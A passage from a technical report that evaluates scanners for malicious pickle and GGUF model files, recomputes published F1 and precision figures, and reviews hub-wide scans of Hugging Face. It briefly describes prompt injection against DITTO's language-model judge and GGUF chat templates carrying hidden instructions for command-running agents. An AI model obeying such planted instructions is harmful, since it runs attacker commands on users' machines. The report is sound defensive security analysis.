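Some of the misses were failed scans rather than files the scanner judged safe. ModelAudit's only failure on the function tests was a scan that hung, so a company that blocks unfinished scans would have stopped that file. Ali and Case attribute several of Fickling's packaging misses to its inability to read PyTorch's containers. But Trail of Bits says Fickling can inspect several kinds of PyTorch file if the user installs an optional component, so part of its low score may come from how the group installed or called it.

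ModelShield's perfect score should be interpreted differently from a static scanner's because ModelShield is a dynamic tool, which monitors what a model does when it loads or runs. The 25 pickle-based files differ in the functions and packaging that a static scanner examines, but in all of them the payload tries to read the same kind of key. The score is therefore good evidence that new functions and packaging don't hide this behaviour from ModelShield, but much weaker evidence that it would detect other harmful behaviour.

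Ali and Case chose that payload because it has an observable effect. With a payload that only prints a message, ModelShield would probably have missed many of the same files, as it did in the PickleBall corpus.

### From a list of variants to the chance of an attack getting through

ModelScan missed 16 of the 25 pickle-based variants, or 64%. It's tempting to conclude that 64% of real attacks would get past it, but that would be true only if attackers used each variant equally often. The share that gets past is

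share missed = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + aₙmₙ

where a is the share of attacks that use a particular variant, and m is 1 if the scanner misses that variant and 0 if it catches it. A retest gives the values of m. It does not give the values of a, which depend on what attackers know and how much effort they make.

The next table applies three assumptions about attackers to the same scan results (own calculations).

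| Scanner | Attackers use only the five well-known functions | Attackers pick one of the 25 variants at random | Attackers test first and choose a variant that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 0% missed | 64% missed | 100% missed |
| PickleScan | 0% missed | 44% missed | 100% missed |
| Fickling | 0% missed | 28% missed | 100% missed |
| ModelAudit | 0% missed | 24% missed | 100% missed |

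A published percentage resembles the middle column, which is probably the least realistic, because careless attackers copy a well-known example and careful ones test their files first.

Some evidence suggests that attackers read this research. Ali and Case found a real attack on Hugging Face that used one of the packaging methods described by Liu and colleagues, and they believe it is the first documented case. One case shows that the list is relevant, but not how common each variant is.

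Running several scanners helps, as Nice's results would suggest. Together, the four static scanners caught 20 of the 25 variants (own count), compared with 19 for ModelAudit alone. The one extra detection comes with the false positives of all four programs, and a careful attacker could still use one of the five variants that they all missed.

### How quickly the scores go out of date

An evasion score applies to one version of a scanner. According to Lutra Security's *Fickling has Static Analysis Bypass via Incomplete Dangerous Module Blocklist* (2026), Fickling failed to flag several high-risk Python modules before version 0.1.7. Ali and Case used version 0.1.11, which scored 15 out of 15, but an older version might have scored lower. JFrog found three ways to bypass PickleScan and worked with its maintainer to fix them, so a score from before those fixes could be too low for the current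 version.

Hugging Face's overall label for one of the Keras exploits depended on a single update. Only Protect AI's scanner flagged the file, using a rule that covers this type of threat, and without that detection the label would have been "Safe". Hugging Face had announced new rules from Protect AI after the flaw became public, and cited the flaw as an example of what they could detect.

Fixes may also explain part of why the best scanner in Liu and colleagues' study missed 89% of the functions, while Fickling missed none in the retest. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the scanners' makers, and their work was public by February 2026, when Ohayon and colleagues used nine evasive files based on it to test SafePickle. Ali and Case published their results months later. But Ali and Case used a small selection of the functions, and the two studies may not have tested the same scanners.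 We can't separate these causes without running old and new versions of the scanners on all 133 functions.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, report that one of their three new attacks had a 63% evasion rate across the scanners they tested. In the same paper, six of eight scanners detected an example of the attacks Liu and colleagues had disclosed earlier. This is only one example, but newer attacks should generally have higher evasion rates because scanner makers have had less time to respond.

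A scanner can score higher after a fix without getting better at recognising new attacks. If its maker adds 15 published functions to a denylist, the scanner will catch all 15 in the next test, but its chance of catching an unpublished sixteenth may be unchanged. To measure that chance, a tester needs variants that the maker has not seen.

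## Detectors that learn from examples or use a language model

A detector that doesn't rely on a list of dangerous functions might recognise an attack that uses functions nobody has listed. SafePickle and DynaHug learn from example files, while DITTO uses a language model to judge what a file would do. Their accuracy depends on the examples or the language model, and SafePickle and DynaHug both did much worse on files from another collection.

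### SafePickle: counting instructions

SafePickle, which Ohayon and colleagues built, lists a file's pickle instructions without running them and calculates each type's share of the total. For example, if 40 of a file's 1,000 instructions are REDUCE, its value for REDUCE is 4%. The detector uses only these percentages.

The group trained several classifiers on part of its collection of 648 benign and 79 malicious files. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On the files held back for testing, it detected 87.5% of the malicious files and correctly labeled 96.9% of the benign ones.

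The percentages leave out the names of the callables, their arguments and the order of the instructions. The introduction's example file, which calls `print` to display "hello", could have the same percentages if it ran a system command instead. A short payload also barely changes the percentages in a large model. The models in PickleBench average about 3,000 loading steps, so five extra ones would change any percentage by less than 0.2 points (own calculation).

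It is therefore unclear what the random forest learned. Many malicious files on Hugging Face may be small demonstrations that contain little besides the payload, which would give them an unusual mix of instructions. If so, SafePickle would do worse on a full-sized model that contains a payload.

Nambiar and colleagues ran a related test with a version of their own detector that looked only at pickle instructions. It caught all 2,025 malicious files, nearly all of which were ordinary models with injected payloads, but it also flagged all 2,025 benign models. This version used a different learning method from the random forest, so the result is only weak evidence against SafePickle.

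SafePickle also caught all nine evasive files that Ohayon and colleagues recreated from published work, and all five working malware samples in a separate test. The paper gives no false positive rate for harmless files packaged in the same unusual ways, so SafePickle may have flagged the malicious ones because of their packaging or small size.

### The F1 scores reported for SafePickle

The paper reports an F1 of 0.90 for the random forest and 0.07 to 0.63 for the existing scanners, but these figures mix two different measures. The published percentages fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 benign files, or 20% of the collection. The random forest would then have caught 14 of the 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of the 130 benign ones, which gives

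F1 = 2 × 14 ÷ (2 × 14 + 4 + 2) = 0.82

The reported 0.90 matches the macro F1, which also averages in the score for benign files. In the next table, only the "Reported F1" column comes from the paper; the rest are this report's calculations.

| Detector | Malicious caught | Benign passed | Reported F1 | Ordinary F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 14 of 16 | 126 of 130 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
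| CatBoost | 14 of 16 | 121 of 130 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Autoencoder | 13 of 16 | 123 of 130 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Local outlier factor | 14 of 16 | 118 of 130 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Fickling | 16 of 28 | 42 of 49 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| PickleScan | 77 of 79 | 0 of 648 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The first three rows are SafePickle classifiers trained on both benign and malicious files. The figure for CatBoost, another method that combines decision trees, is also a macro F1. The figure for the autoencoder, a type of neural network, matches neither macro nor ordinary F1. Local outlier factor, which learned from benign files only, has an ordinary F1, as do most of the existing scanners. ModelScan's reported 0.187 is close to 0.196, the ordinary F1 for flagging every file.

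The random forest still has the best score on this collection by either measure, but its lead over Fickling shrinks from 0.27 to 0.20 if both are scored with an ordinary F1. Fickling's percentages are consistent with only 77 or 154 of the 727 files. The test set is also small. With 14 of 16 malicious files caught, the true detection rate could be from about 62% to 98% (own calculation, at 95% confidence).

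Mixing up macro and ordinary F1 changes the result on the PickleBall corpus. The group retrained the random forest there and reported an F1 of 0.91 for it and 0.87 for PickleScan. The percentages fit a test set of 14 malicious and 52 benign files, on which the random forest's ordinary F1 is 0.86. Both tools have a macro F1 of 0.91, so they tie on that measure (own calculations).

### SafePickle on files from another collection

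Ohayon and colleagues also tested the original random forest on the PickleBall corpus without retraining it. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones, so its false positive rate rose from 3% to 39%. This is about 100 false alarms among 255 benign files (own calculation), far more than chance would explain if the true rate were still 3%.

A detector that raises more alarms will usually catch more attacks too, so the higher detection rate isn't evidence that this detector generalises well. The gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate fell from 84 percentage points to 54 (own calculation).

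The random forest probably raised the 100 false alarms because it had learned what benign files look like in one collection. The PickleBall corpus has dozens of similar models from a few libraries, so the false alarms could come from a few repeated mistakes.

The similarity also inflates the retrained scores. If researchers split such a corpus at random, many test files will closely resemble training files. A stricter test would train the detector without any models from one library, test it on that library's models, and repeat this for each of the other libraries.

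The F1 scores for the transfer test are also doubtful. The paper reports 0.81 for the random forest, but its detection rates imply an ordinary F1 of 0.50 to 0.60 and a macro F1 of 0.63 to 0.67, depending on how many malicious files the group tested (own calculation). The figures for CatBoost and the autoencoder match neither measure. The abstract presents SafePickle as better than the PickleBall loader, 0.81 to 0.76, but the corrected figures put SafePickle below PickleBall. The same table gives PickleScan 0.87, which is higher than even the reported 0.81.

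SafePickle's speed is also hard to judge. The paper reports 0.9 milliseconds per file for the random forest and 0.016 for CatBoost, and says both times include extracting the instructions. The CatBoost figure would leave less than 0.016 milliseconds to read and process a model file, so the times probably cover only the classifier's prediction.

### DynaHug: learning how harmless models behave

DynaHug monitors what a model does while it loads. Nambiar and colleagues collected about 2,000 of the most-liked PyTorch models for each of three tasks, loaded them in an isolated container, and recorded which system calls each model made and how often. For each task, they trained a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. This method suits the problem because many harmless models are available to learn from but few malicious ones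 are known.

| Task | Benign flagged | Real malicious caught | Injected malicious caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 | 0.996 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 | 0.989 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 | 0.993 |

These are very good results for injected payloads. The benign test files for text generation include clean models that the group also injected payloads into, and DynaHug flagged only one benign file in total. It must therefore have reacted to the payloads rather than the models around them. But the 2,000 injected files for each task contain only 84 different payloads.

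The results for real malicious models are less certain. DynaHug missed 4 of the 17 for feature extraction (24%), although the paper's text gives a detection rate of at least 92.8% for every task. These misses barely lower F1 because the injected files vastly outnumber the real ones. If DynaHug had missed all 17, its F1 would have fallen only from 0.993 to 0.990 (own calculation). The perfect score for text generation isn't from a fully independent test, because the group used about half of the 25 real malicious models to choose the detector's settings.

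The paper also reports that DynaHug's F1 is 44% higher than PickleScan's, which was 0.69. Almost all of this gap comes from 1,000 injected files whose payloads use little-known Python packages. PickleScan caught 44 of these and 1,023 of the other 1,025 malicious files. Without the 1,000 files, both tools would have an F1 above 0.998 (own calculation). These payloads show a weakness of denylists, but they work only on a computer that has the package they use installed.

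Ali and Case later ran the text-generation version of DynaHug on the PickleBall corpus, and it flagged all 336 files. The mismatch in tasks between the training files and the corpus may not be the only reason. Nambiar and colleagues also limited the training files to those with the standard name that Hugging Face's Transformers library uses for PyTorch weights, while the PickleBall corpus includes many models from libraries such as YOLOv11 and flair.

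A change of computer may have contributed too. Nambiar and colleagues warn that the recorded system calls vary with the software environment and the available hardware. In another test, Ali and Case found that DynaHug gave every model it could load the same score, including a harmless one. With one of the formulas that the DynaHug team tried, the score is

score = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

Here x is the new model's record of system calls, the xᵢ are training examples, and the other symbols are constants. A negative score counts as malicious. If x is far from every training example, all the exponential terms are close to zero and the score is about −ρ. We would therefore expect identical scores if every record from the new computer were far from every training example, whatever the model did. Running a harmless text-generation model from the original test set on the same computer would show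 whether this happened.

DynaHug could have detected at most five of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. It could load only nine of them, and the payloads in four of those run only when someone uses the model, after DynaHug has stopped monitoring.

### Giving a language model the evidence

Nambiar and colleagues also gave two language models the same task and the same filtered records of the system calls. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 2,025 benign models (0.6%) and missed 221 of 2,025 malicious ones (10.9%), including 5 of the 25 real ones. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 missed only 15 malicious models but flagged 1,337 benign ones (66%).

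Ali and Case used the newer GPT-5.5 to look for attacks that ModelShield had missed among 10,000 models. It found the file that runs `touch`, but also raised false alarms. For example, it labeled one model malicious with high confidence because Python had checked its list of library folders twice. Ali and Case use the language model only to suggest new patterns, which a person reviews.

System calls are a difficult kind of evidence because loading a harmless model produces so many of them. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, instead gives the language model a short account of what the pickle instructions would do. It works in four steps:

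1. DITTO starts loading the file with the framework's own function, such as PyTorch's `torch.load`. It takes over when that function reaches the pickle data, so it finds the same data that a user's computer would.
2. It simulates the pickle instructions. It carries out routine steps, but when the file tries to import, call or change something that isn't on PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO records the attempt without running it.
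3. It works backwards from each suspicious step, keeps the earlier steps that it depends on, and drops the rest. This shortens the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A language model describes how the file uses each suspicious callable, then labels the whole file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

A YOLO model that uses `getattr` to fetch part of itself can pass this test, but a file that uses `getattr` to reach a system command should fail. The allowlist only determines what the language model needs to examine.

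The third step improves accuracy as well as speed. When the group gave the language model the full record, false positives rose from 7 to 50, and eight files got no verdict.

### DITTO's results on its makers' benchmark

DITTO read all 1,051 files in PickleBench. Over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open language model, it missed none of the 92 malicious files and flagged an average of 7 of the 959 benign ones. Its FNR was 0%, its FPR was 0.7% and its F1 was 0.966. A summary box in the paper gives the F1 as 0.996, but the results table and the counts support 0.966.

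Qin and colleagues also built the benchmark, partly from files they had used to show the weaknesses of other scanners. These include nine evasive files of kinds that DITTO's design specifically addresses, and 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe". This choice of files probably makes DITTO's lead larger than it would be on an independent test set.

It doesn't account for the whole lead, though. On the part of the benchmark that comes from the PickleBall corpus, ModelScan's F1 is about 0.88. Even if all seven of DITTO's false positives were in that part, its F1 there would be 0.96 (own calculations). But the corpus was already public when the group developed DITTO, so they could have tuned the detector to these files. A test by another group on newer files would be more convincing, especially after what happened to DynaHug.

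The benchmark also contains little that would test DITTO's own weak point, which is that an attacker could include text in a file telling the language model to ignore the payload. Qin and colleagues tried this separately with one file, and DITTO still detected the attack. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that DITTO would detect attacks by people who can keep trying different wordings.

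### Why DITTO raised false alarms

The group examined all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven, the language model's verdict contradicted its own analysis. For a model from Nvidia, for example, the analysis described a normal loading process and identified nothing malicious, but the verdict was "likely malicious". In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information to show that an unusual step was harmless, so the language model treated the step as malicious.

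The seven contradictions might be fairly easy to fix, perhaps by asking the language model again when its verdict doesn't match its explanation. Fixing them would lower the false positive rate from 0.7% to about 0.45% (own calculation). The other 13 are harder to fix, because DITTO would need to supply more context without bringing back the irrelevant detail that caused 50 false positives.

### Changing the language model

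Qin and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, leaving the rest of DITTO unchanged.

| Language model | Benign flagged | Malicious missed | F1 | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 of 959 | 0 of 92 | 0.966 | 4.2 seconds |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 of 959 | 24 of 92 | 0.830 | 1.5 seconds |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 of 959 | 0 of 92 | 1.000 | 1.1 seconds |

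Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes, while GPT-4.1-nano missed 26% of the malicious files. According to the group, the missed files contained obvious proof-of-concept payloads, such as a command that prints a message. GPT-4.1-nano passed these files because the payloads did no damage, even though it had instructions to treat anything beyond loading the model as malicious.

The ranking depends on whether harmless demonstrations count as malicious. If those 24 files counted as benign, GPT-4.1-nano would have the best F1 (0.98), followed by Gemini-3.1-flash-lite (0.85) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.81) (own calculations). Some of the other 68 malicious files may also be harmless demonstrations, which would change the scores again.

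On the benchmark's own labels, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite is clearly the best of the three, but its perfect score comes from the same files used to compare them. By the rule of three, it could still flag up to about 0.3% of similar benign files (own calculation). Replacing the language model could also change DITTO's accuracy, so published scores need to include the exact model name.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO takes about four seconds per model, roughly 20 times as long as PickleScan, and the language model accounts for 96% of DITTO's time. Someone who downloads a single model would hardly notice the wait. Scanning the 9,544 recent pickle models that the group found on Hugging Face one after another would take about 11 hours, compared with 33 minutes for PickleScan (own calculations). The times for the three language models also depend on the companies' servers, so they don't show which model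 is inherently faster.

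## Scans of whole model hubs and the rarity of malicious files

A quarter of the models in the PickleBall corpus are malicious, but most large scans of Hugging Face since 2024 have found only about one in every few thousand. When attacks are this rare, even a scanner with a low false positive rate raises many more false alarms than correct ones. Missed attacks are also very hard to count, because nobody can check every file on a hub by hand.

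### Two scans from 2024

The larger of the two scans used MalHug, which Zhao and colleagues built. They ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. The scan covered 705,991 model repositories, of which 133,058 contained no model.

To scan a pickle file, MalHug lists its instructions, looks for ones that can import or call something, and uses Fickling to turn suspicious files into readable code. It then traces data through that code, for example from a stored command to a function that runs commands, and compares the code with patterns from known attacks. Researchers reviewed the results by hand.

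The first stage produced mostly harmless hits. Zhao and colleagues list 3,960 suspicious functions, layers and operations in model files. Of these, 3,775 (95%, own calculation) were calls to `getattr`, and the researchers found no malicious use among them. The remaining hits were 78 calls to functions such as `exec` in pickle files, 72 Keras Lambda layers and 35 TensorFlow operations.

They identified 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle-based formats and 15 in Keras. A model can contain several suspicious calls, so the 78 calls and the 76 models don't match one to one. Still, given these counts, a pickle scan that recognised harmless `getattr` calls would probably have raised few false alarms on the hub at that time.

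The count of 91 models is a minimum, because MalHug used Fickling and ModelScan for its first filtering and would probably have missed any attack that both overlooked. It also couldn't scan models with restricted access. But some of the 91 are researchers' proofs of concept. The paper gives no false positive or false negative rate, because no good labelled test set existed.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* covers far fewer models, but it reports the false alarms. Its tracer flagged 86 models, and 72 of them were false positives, which matches the 84% that Ali and Case later reported.

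That 84% is the share of alarms that were wrong. The false positive rate was only 0.56%, or 72 of 12,959 harmless models (own calculation). All 72 false alarms had the same cause, so one exception in the tracer's rules would have removed them.

### Three scans from 2026

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* scanned PyTorch and Keras models from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories and found 23 malicious models, with no false positives.

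Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and report 105 more among 224,164 models.

Only two models in each period were real-world malware, or about one in 52,500 Hugging Face models in the first period and one in 112,000 in the second (own calculations). Most of the others in the first period were demonstrations by people testing scanners.

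At Hugging Face's rate, we would expect about 12 malicious models in the ModelScope sample and four in the Kaggle sample (own calculation). Finding none suggests that these hubs have fewer malicious models, or at least fewer uploaded as demonstrations. But a few accounts often upload malicious models in batches, so a small sample can easily miss them all.

The most recent scan looked for something different from the earlier ones. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five use GGUF, a format for running language models locally.

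In these five GGUF models, the attackers altered the chat template, a small script that arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. In two models, the altered template instructed the model to show the user a command that would start a Windows program hidden in the file. In the other three, it included instructions meant for AI agents that can run commands. GGUF stores data, and loading one of these models does not run the attacker's code. The attack works only if the user runs the command or the agent follows the instructions.

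The table shows how much the results differ. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Scan | Models or repositories | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 exploit study | 12,973 models | 14 | 1 in 927 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 repositories | 91 | 1 in 7,758 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 models | 23 | 1 in 3,390 |
| Ali and Case, Hugging Face, March to May | 105,000 models | 41 | 1 in 2,561 |
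| Ali and Case, ModelScope and Kaggle | 40,000 models | 0 | none found |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Some scans covered only file formats that can carry code, while Zhao and colleagues included empty repositories. The scans also differ in their dates and definitions of "malicious".

Düzgün's rate is lowest partly because most of the repositories contain no GGUF file. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, which gives a rate of one in 45,000 (own calculation). Either denominator is defensible, because only GGUF allowed the hidden program, but other formats can also come with a chat template.

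Five is also unlikely to be the total number of malicious models on Hugging Face that day. Ali and Case list 29 of their 41 as still online in September (own count). Unless Hugging Face had removed all 29 by late November, the hub held malicious pickle-based models not among Düzgün's five.

Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the article's title refers to victims. Based on the figures in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the two models with the Windows program account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Copies from before 26 November contain the program but not the altered template that prompts users to start it. The count dates from 27 November, so many of these downloads may have been inactive copies.

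### From 82% precision to about 1%

On the PickleBall corpus, 82% of ModelScan's alarms were correct. The same error rates would give a very different result on a hub.

Suppose that a sample of 10,000 models contains eight malicious ones:

1. ModelScan flags about 7 of the 8 malicious models (89.3%).
2. It also flags about 634 of the 9,992 harmless models (6.3%).
3. Only 7 of the 641 alarms are correct, which is a precision of about 1.1%.

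The general formula is

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate (the share of all models that are malicious), r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. The table keeps ModelScan's r and f the same and changes only π (own calculations).

| Share of models that are malicious | Precision | False alarms per malicious model caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (PickleBall corpus) | 82% | 0.2 |
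| 1% | 12% | 7 |
| 8 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 89 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% | 711 |

Other scanners would also have low precision if eight in 10,000 models were malicious. At the error rates that Ali and Case measured on the corpus, PickleScan's precision would be 1.2% and ModelAudit's 0.2%. DITTO, which flagged 7 of the 959 harmless models in PickleBench, would reach about 10% (own calculations).

For half of ModelScan's alarms to be correct at this base rate, its false positive rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.07%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would have to scan about 4,200 harmless models without a false alarm (own calculations).

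A small test set can miss a false positive rate that would seriously reduce a scanner's precision on a hub, where malicious files are rare. ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall corpus, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, its precision on a hub could be as low as 4% (own calculations). The tool in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* raised no false alarms among nearly 78,000 hub models, which is much stronger evidence of a low false positive rate.

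### What happened in a sample of 10,000 models

Ali and Case ran four static scanners (ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit) on 10,000 of the models they had collected. They then checked by hand the 565 models that at least one scanner had flagged, and found that eight were malicious and 557 were harmless.

The combined precision was therefore 1.4%, and the combined false positive rate was 5.6% (own calculations). Someone would have to check about 71 flagged models to find one malicious one. If the rest of the Hugging Face sample were similar, the 105,000 models uploaded over six weeks would produce about 5,900 alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about 25 working weeks.

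The observed 1.4% is close to the 1.1% in the worked example, partly by coincidence. The example covers ModelScan alone and predicts 634 false alarms, while all four scanners together raised only 557 in the real sample.

Fickling's results differ even more between the PickleBall corpus and the hub sample. Ali and Case report that it flagged all 252 harmless models in the corpus, but it can't have flagged more than 5.6% of those in the hub sample. One likely reason is that many new uploads use formats such as Safetensors, which contain nothing for a pickle scanner to flag. Another is that Fickling's score on the corpus may include failed scans that Ali and Case counted as errors.

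An error rate from the corpus therefore does not reliably predict how many alarms a hub will produce. The main point of the worked example still holds, because precision was also very low in the real sample.

### Why nobody knows how many attacks a scanner misses

To calculate a false negative rate, researchers need to know how many files are malicious, including those no tool has found. Nobody knows that number for a hub, so researchers can measure recall only on a list of known malicious files, and the result depends on who made the list.

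Ali and Case tested the static scanners on the 41 models that ModelShield had found.

| Scanner | Models flagged | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 41 | 100% |

ModelShield's 100% score is guaranteed, because the list includes only models that it detected. The other scores are real results, but only for the kinds of attack that ModelShield can detect.

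The list is also especially difficult for ModelScan and PickleScan. Ten of the 41 repositories have names that refer to bypassing ModelScan or to a gap in its denylist, and another nine have names that refer to bypassing PickleScan or a "pickle scanner" (own count). People apparently made these files to get past those two scanners. None of the names mentions Fickling or ModelAudit, so those scanners may be ahead partly because fewer people were trying to evade them.

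ModelAudit missed three of the 41 models because its scans of them never finished. A company that blocks any file that doesn't get a verdict would therefore have stopped all 41 using ModelAudit alone.

In Ali and Case's breakdown by format, Fickling caught all 19 plain pickle files among the 41 models, and ModelAudit caught the other 22. Together, the two scanners caught every model on the list (own calculation). This contradicts Ali and Case's conclusion that the list includes models that no other scanner they tested had detected.

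Hugging Face's own malware scanner did worse. According to the same paper, it had flagged six of the 41 models, and some of the files in a seventh, when Ali and Case scanned them. This is surprising because Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which caught 23 when they ran it themselves. Hugging Face may have used a different version or not yet finished some scans, or the paper may be counting only some of its warnings.

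The sample of 10,000 allows a fairer test of ModelShield because the static scanners selected the files. ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models. Two of the others crashed before their payloads could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further that ModelShield classifies as harmful. ModelShield's recall was therefore 63%, but with so few files the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91% (own calculation).

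If ModelShield caught 63% of the malicious models in the full Hugging Face sample, its 41 detections would imply a total of about 66, with a plausible range of about 45 to 170 (own calculations). These estimates exclude any attacks that the static scanners would also have missed.

There is a standard way to estimate the number of cases that two searches both missed. If one search finds *a* malicious models, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then

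total ≈ a × b ÷ c

Capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate the total number of malicious models from the overlap between two sets of scan results. In the 10,000 models, the static scanners found eight malicious ones. ModelShield apparently found five, all of which the static scanners had also flagged. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives 8 × 5 ÷ 5 = 8, which would mean that the scanners missed none (own calculation).

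That estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the two searches miss files independently. Scanners often have trouble with the same files. For example, a static scanner may be unable to read an unusual format that also fails to load in ModelShield's test environment. If both methods miss the same kind of attack, the estimate leaves out those files.

Checking a random sample by hand would avoid this problem, but it would take a lot of work. If one in every 10,000 models were malicious and missed by scanners, researchers would have to inspect about 30,000 random models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one (own calculation).

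### Malicious models that scanners missed

Individual cases can show that scanners miss real attacks, but not how often. The clearest recent case is the model from March 2026 that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the user's computer. Ali and Case found it three days after its upload. By then it had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

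The model's description suggested a Qwen2 language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. Comparing the two sizes would have raised suspicion. ModelAudit caught the file in the later test, so existing software could have detected this attack. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the report.

The other real-world malware among the 41 models collected information about the computer and sent it over the internet. Hugging Face had flagged it, and it had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case list it as still online in September 2026, so a correct warning doesn't necessarily lead to removal.

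In February 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company that sells its own scanning product, described two models with reverse shells that Hugging Face had not marked "unsafe". The company had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

The two models used an unusual archive format, which probably explains why PickleScan missed them. The format also prevented PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attempt to trick ordinary users. They are therefore good evidence of a gap in PickleScan but weak evidence that anyone was in danger.

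ReversingLabs also found a more general problem with damaged pickle files. A payload near the beginning can run before Python reaches the damaged part, but PickleScan reported an error on such a file without warning about the dangerous function. Hugging Face changed PickleScan after the report.

JFrog (2025) describes another miss, in which Hugging Face had marked a model safe even though loading it also downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. A scanner that examined only the first file would have found no payload, just an instruction that could fetch another model.

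Attackers can also spread malware without a model file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a repository from November 2026 that contained Python files for stealing passwords but no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, but it disabled all 13 related repositories the same day. JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of real victims. Whether this counts as a false negative depends on what the scanner is meant to check, since the repository had no model files to scan.

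### False alarm figures from the companies involved

The best-known figure comes from JFrog, which makes one of the scanners on Hugging Face. In March 2025, the company reported that more than 96% of the models the hub had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. Its article doesn't give the number of models analysed or explain how JFrog confirmed which were harmless.

JFrog was announcing its own scanner, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to other scanners' mistakes. Its figure is still plausible, because it is close to the 98% that Ohayon and colleagues report and because low precision is expected when malicious models are rare. For example, if one model in 10,000 is malicious and a scanner catches it but also flags 0.24% of the harmless ones, 96% of its alarms will be wrong (own calculation).

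JFrog also uses 96% for a different claim, stating in its press release that its scanner eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce (JFrog, 2025). Suppose that 1,000 models are labeled "unsafe" and 960 of them are harmless. Removing 96% of those false alarms would leave 38 alongside the 40 malicious models, so about half of the remaining alarms would still be wrong (own calculation), whereas removing all 960 would leave no false alarms.

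Users can't tell from either claim how many malicious models JFrog's scanner wrongly clears. The press release mentions 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified, but JFrog's scanner selected them, so this count has the same limitation as ModelShield's 41. In its documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, JFrog acknowledges both false positives and false negatives in Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label but gives no rate for either.

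Protect AI, the maker of ModelScan, has published larger counts that are easy to misread. In January 2024, its *Taking Security at Face Value* reported that ModelScan had checked over 400,000 models and found 3,354 with functions that can run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those models "unsafe".

Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) described the 3,354 models as containing "malicious code", a much stronger claim than the announcement made. ModelScan flagged about 0.8% of the models it checked, while Zhao and colleagues found that about 0.013% of repositories were malicious in a scan later that year. Most of the 3,354 were therefore probably harmless, and the 1,347 without an "unsafe" label can't all count as false negatives.

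By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories with Guardian, its commercial scanner. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Guardian flags the ability to run code "regardless of intent", because an attacker can make a payload look innocent. That policy is reasonable for a cautious company, but the 51,700 flagged models may include harmless ones. Protect AI doesn't report how many of them it confirmed as malicious.

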